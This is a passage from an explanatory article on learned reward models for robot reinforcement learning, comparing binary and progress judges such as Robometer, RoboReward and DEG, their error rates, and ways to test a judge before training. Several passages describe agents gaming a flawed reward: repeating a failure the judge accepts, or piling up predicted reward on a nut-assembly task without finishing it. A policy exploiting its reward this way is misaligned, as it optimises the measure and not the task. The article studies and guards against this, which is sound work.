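| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking is the more useful measure for reinforcement learning, because a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect correlation on successful videos. ReWiND's scores rose moderately with time but hardly separated good attempts from bad ones. Comparisons and failed attempts helped Robometer mainly with ranking. Its ranking score was 0.31 when it learned only from progress labels, rising to 0.54 with comparisons and to 0.64 when failed attempts were added too.

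### The same agent with binary and progress rewards

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained the same agent with different learned rewards on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The agent started from a policy learned from demonstrations. They fine-tuned one vision-language model to predict success as 0 or 1, another to predict progress from 0 to 1, and a third to predict progress on the five-point scale. Each model judged the whole video once, at the end of an attempt.

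Over three runs per reward, both progress rewards worked almost as well as the true success signal, while the learned binary reward did significantly worse. The true signal was also binary, so the poor result must have come from errors in the learned reward, not sparsity. Errors may do more harm in a binary reward because mistaking a nearly finished task for a finished one changes the reward from 0 to 1, but changes a five-point score only from 4 to 5.

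Their real-robot experiment supports this reading. A robot arm practised two tasks for 6,000 steps each, with rewards from a person or from a model. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave progress scores at the end of each attempt. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
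| Starting policy, no practice | 5% | 10% |
| Person, 0 or 1 | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 1 to 5 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 1 to 5 | 10% | 45% |

The accurate binary reward led to better results than the less accurate progress scores, although the difference between 80% and 90% is only two trials. Both tasks also began with a policy that sometimes succeeded, which favours a sparse reward.

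*Robometer* describes a test in which agents learned from scratch to close a drawer or a microwave door in simulation, with five runs per reward. The researchers chose these tasks because agents with a success-only reward eventually solved them nearly every time, which makes learning speed easy to compare. Agents rewarded by a version of Robometer trained on other tasks in the same simulator needed between a quarter and a half as many steps as the success-only agents. The reward model scored every step, so it could guide the agent within an attempt as well as rank attempts. A version trained only on progress labels was less efficient, so denser output alone does not explain the full gain.

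The researchers also compared rewards by training policies only on fixed recordings from a real robot. The recordings for one task, putting bread in a toy oven, contained 30 successes and 45 failures. On this task and a second one, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the better of two alternatives, a success-only reward and RoboReward. RoboReward did about as well as the success-only reward, even though the researchers had it score the video at every step.

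### When the dense reward alone does worse

A vision-language model can also plan a route for the robot. In *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the reward comes from these steps:

1. A program marks possible grasping and target points on a picture of the scene and lays a grid over it.
2. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, chooses among the points and lists the grid squares that the gripper should pass through.
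3. At each step, the program finds the square closest to the gripper and measures the distance d, in pixels, to the next square on the list.
4. A separate vision-language model, fine-tuned on the task, judges whether the task is finished. If so, the reward is 1. Otherwise, it is

r = 0.5 · (1 − tanh(λ(d − φ)))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so the reward rises as the gripper approaches the next square. On the real robot, λ was 0.02 and φ was 100. A gripper 50 pixels from its next square receives a reward of 0.88, whether or not it is holding anything.

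In a simulated sorting task with three runs per reward, the dense reward alone did worse than the success reward alone, and the combination did best. This may be because, under the dense reward's formula, a robot that follows the planned route with an empty gripper earns nearly as much as one that does the task, so it needs the success reward to tell the two apart.

Lee, Xie and colleagues compared the combination with the success reward alone on a real robot arm. They first trained the policies on either 100 or 20 demonstrations of the task, along with other robot data. The robot then practised for 30,000 steps after 100 demonstrations and 45,000 steps after 20.

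| Task | 100 demonstrations, success only | 100 demonstrations, combined | 20 demonstrations, success only | 20 demonstrations, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cloth off a cube | 80% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Sweeping almonds | 70% | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| Putting a spatula on a plate | 45% | 65% | 30% | 60% |
| Stacking cubes | 25% | 45% | 15% | 40% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the differences on single tasks are uncertain, but the combination was never worse. Its average advantage was about 13 percentage points with 100 demonstrations and about 26 points with 20 demonstrations. This fits the idea that guidance matters most when the starting policy rarely succeeds.

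The success judge had learned from the demonstrations, so having fewer of them also made it less accurate. Lee, Xie and colleagues therefore asked it four differently worded questions and gave the reward only if all the answers were yes. If the judge wrongly answered yes to each question for 20% of failures, and the errors were independent, only 0.16% of failures would be rewarded. Errors from a single model are unlikely to be independent, so the real benefit is probably smaller. The rule also rejects more successes. If the judge answered yes to each question for 90% of successes, again independently, 66% of successes would be rewarded.

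### Dense rewards from generated videos

A *video generation model* can show the robot what a successful attempt should look like from its current starting position. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called DEG, which fine-tunes an existing video model on three to five recordings of the task. At the start of each attempt, the model takes the first camera image and generates a video of the task being completed.

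A second network learns to give similar descriptions to slightly shifted copies of the same frame and different descriptions to different frames. Let S(t, k) be the similarity between the robot's image at step t and frame k of the generated video. The reward has two parts:

- The coarse part is S(t, k) − S(t − 1, k), where k is the current target frame. Once the similarity passes a loose threshold, the target moves to a later frame.
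- The fine part gives a bonus when the robot's image closely matches a frame later than any it has matched before. The bonus equals the frame's number, so later frames earn more.

The loose threshold lets the robot take a somewhat different path, while the strict one rewards precise contact with objects. The robot cannot keep collecting the bonus by staying at one frame.

Liu, Li and colleagues added DEG to a success-only reward on 16 simulated tasks. Agents struggled to learn from the success-only reward alone. With DEG added, they did about as well as with a hand-written dense reward on most tasks and better on several. In the drawer-opening task, for example, the hand-written reward drew the gripper towards the handle, where it could get stuck pushing from the outside. The generated video showed the gripper rising and coming down behind the handle.

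DEG also worked without any success signal on 12 tasks, where it generally learned faster than earlier video-based methods. This differs from the result with GPT-4o's routes, perhaps because DEG compares whole images, which include the object, and not just the gripper's position. On a real arm, the researchers added DEG to HIL-SERL and allowed up to 25,000 steps for stacking a cube and picking up a banana. The robot learned faster and needed fewer human corrections than with the success reward alone. The main drawback is the time it takes to generate a video for each attempt.

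Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that vision-language models are better at judging success than at estimating progress. They think learned progress rewards can improve a policy that already works but are less useful for training one from scratch. Their method, VLMeg, asks a vision-language model at most one yes/no question per attempt, and only if some image from the attempt resembles the end of a generated video. The model receives the most similar image, the starting image and the last generated frame. This avoids many slow, costly queries, and the model doesn't have to judge images in which the arm hides the object.

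VLMeg did better than five progress-based rewards, including RoboReward and Robometer, on all 12 simulated tasks and three real ones. VLMeg also includes DEG's dense reward to guide exploration, so the experiment supports combining a success judge with dense guidance, but doesn't show that a binary judgement alone is better than a progress score.

### How often the judges are wrong

*Robometer* gives error rates for 100 real-robot attempts, 70 of which failed, across seven tasks. The program flagged an attempt as a failure if the predicted progress fell over time, unless the model predicted success. One of the models, VLAC, estimates the change in progress between two images. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

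| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 0% |
| RoboReward (smaller model) | 31% | 37% |
| Robometer | 23% | 30% |
| VLAC | 5% | 90% |

*FailBench* (2026), a collection of robot attempts for testing such judges, also found a bias towards predicting success when the evidence was unclear. The judges were almost always right when an object's visible movement showed whether the attempt had succeeded, but close to guessing when success depended on contact. On contact-heavy assembly tasks, no model had a *balanced accuracy* above 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so random guessing scores 0.50. A general model would therefore be a poor replacement for a classifier trained to recognise a fully inserted memory module.

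The effect of these errors depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let p be its true success rate, t the share of successes that the judge accepts and f the share of failures it accepts. The share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

On average, Robometer accepts 70% of successful attempts (t = 0.70) and 23% of failed ones (f = 0.23). If the agent succeeds in half its attempts, 75% of the accepted attempts are real successes. If it succeeds in 5%, only 14% of the accepted attempts are real successes. False positives therefore make up the largest share of rewarded attempts early in training, when the agent has few real successes to learn from.

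As with a goal classifier, the most harmful errors are those an agent can repeat. If the judge misses 30% of real successes but accepts a particular failure every time, that failure earns 1 while a real success earns only 0.70 on average. False negatives therefore strengthen the incentive to exploit the judge. They also delay the first reward for a real success, which takes about 1.4 times as many attempts.

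Both kinds of error occurred in Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues' robot experiments. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a closed drawer the full score of 5 and an open one a score of 2. Its written description of the first video included the gripper grasping the handle and pulling, although neither had happened. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected more and more predicted reward but never completed the task.

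*Robometer* reports a count of these errors while a robot learned to take a bowl out of a dish rack. RoboReward declared success 51 times, and 45 of those were wrong, often because the robot had moved a different object. Each false success ended the attempt early. Robometer declared success 18 times and was correct each time. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the robot's success rate had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. In a longer task with two stages, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward, which often counted corn dropped beside the pot as a success.

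### New cameras, robots and instructions

A good average can hide large differences between settings. In Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues' benchmark, the larger RoboReward model's error was 0.10 on one set of videos and 1.39 on another. The sets differ in robot, task and camera position, so these figures don't show which change caused the gap. An unfamiliar robot is not always a problem, since Robometer ranked attempts best on a type of arm missing from its training data.

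The arm's position can affect a vision-language model's judgement even when the object is in full view. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested one model on images of a tap-closing task. When the arm was close to its position in a successful video, every judgement was correct. When it was far from that position, the model accepted only 20% of the successes and rejected 80% of the failures, so it mostly answered no regardless of the outcome. In another test on the same task, adding reference pictures of the finished state raised accuracy from 42% to 100%.

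*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies how paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward for the same attempt. For a coffee-making task, Robometer's predicted progress stalled or fell with a brief instruction but rose consistently with a detailed one.

### Testing a judge before training

An engineer can check for these problems with recordings from the actual robot and camera:

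1. Record at least 100 failures and a few dozen successes. Include attempts by the starting policy, near misses, attempts with the wrong object and views in which the arm hides the result. A person should label them while looking at the scene itself.
2. Measure the share of failures accepted and the share of successes rejected separately. Even if the judge accepts none of 100 representative failures, the true rate could be about 3%.
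3. Put these rates and the starting policy's success rate into the formula above. If the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts and the judge accepts 70% of successes, it must accept fewer than about 4% of failures for most rewarded attempts to be real.
4. For a progress score, check that better failures score higher than worse ones, and that the score falls when the robot drops the object. Also score a video of a robot doing nothing.
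5. Reword the instruction, move the camera slightly and add a picture of the finished task. If the judgements change, choose the most reliable setup and keep it fixed during training.
6. Once training starts, keep comparing the predicted success rate with the real one, as for a goal classifier.

If the vision-language model accepts too many failures as successes, the engineer can ask it several questions and require the answers to agree, fine-tune it on the recorded failures, or train a small goal classifier for the final check and use the vision-language model only to judge progress.
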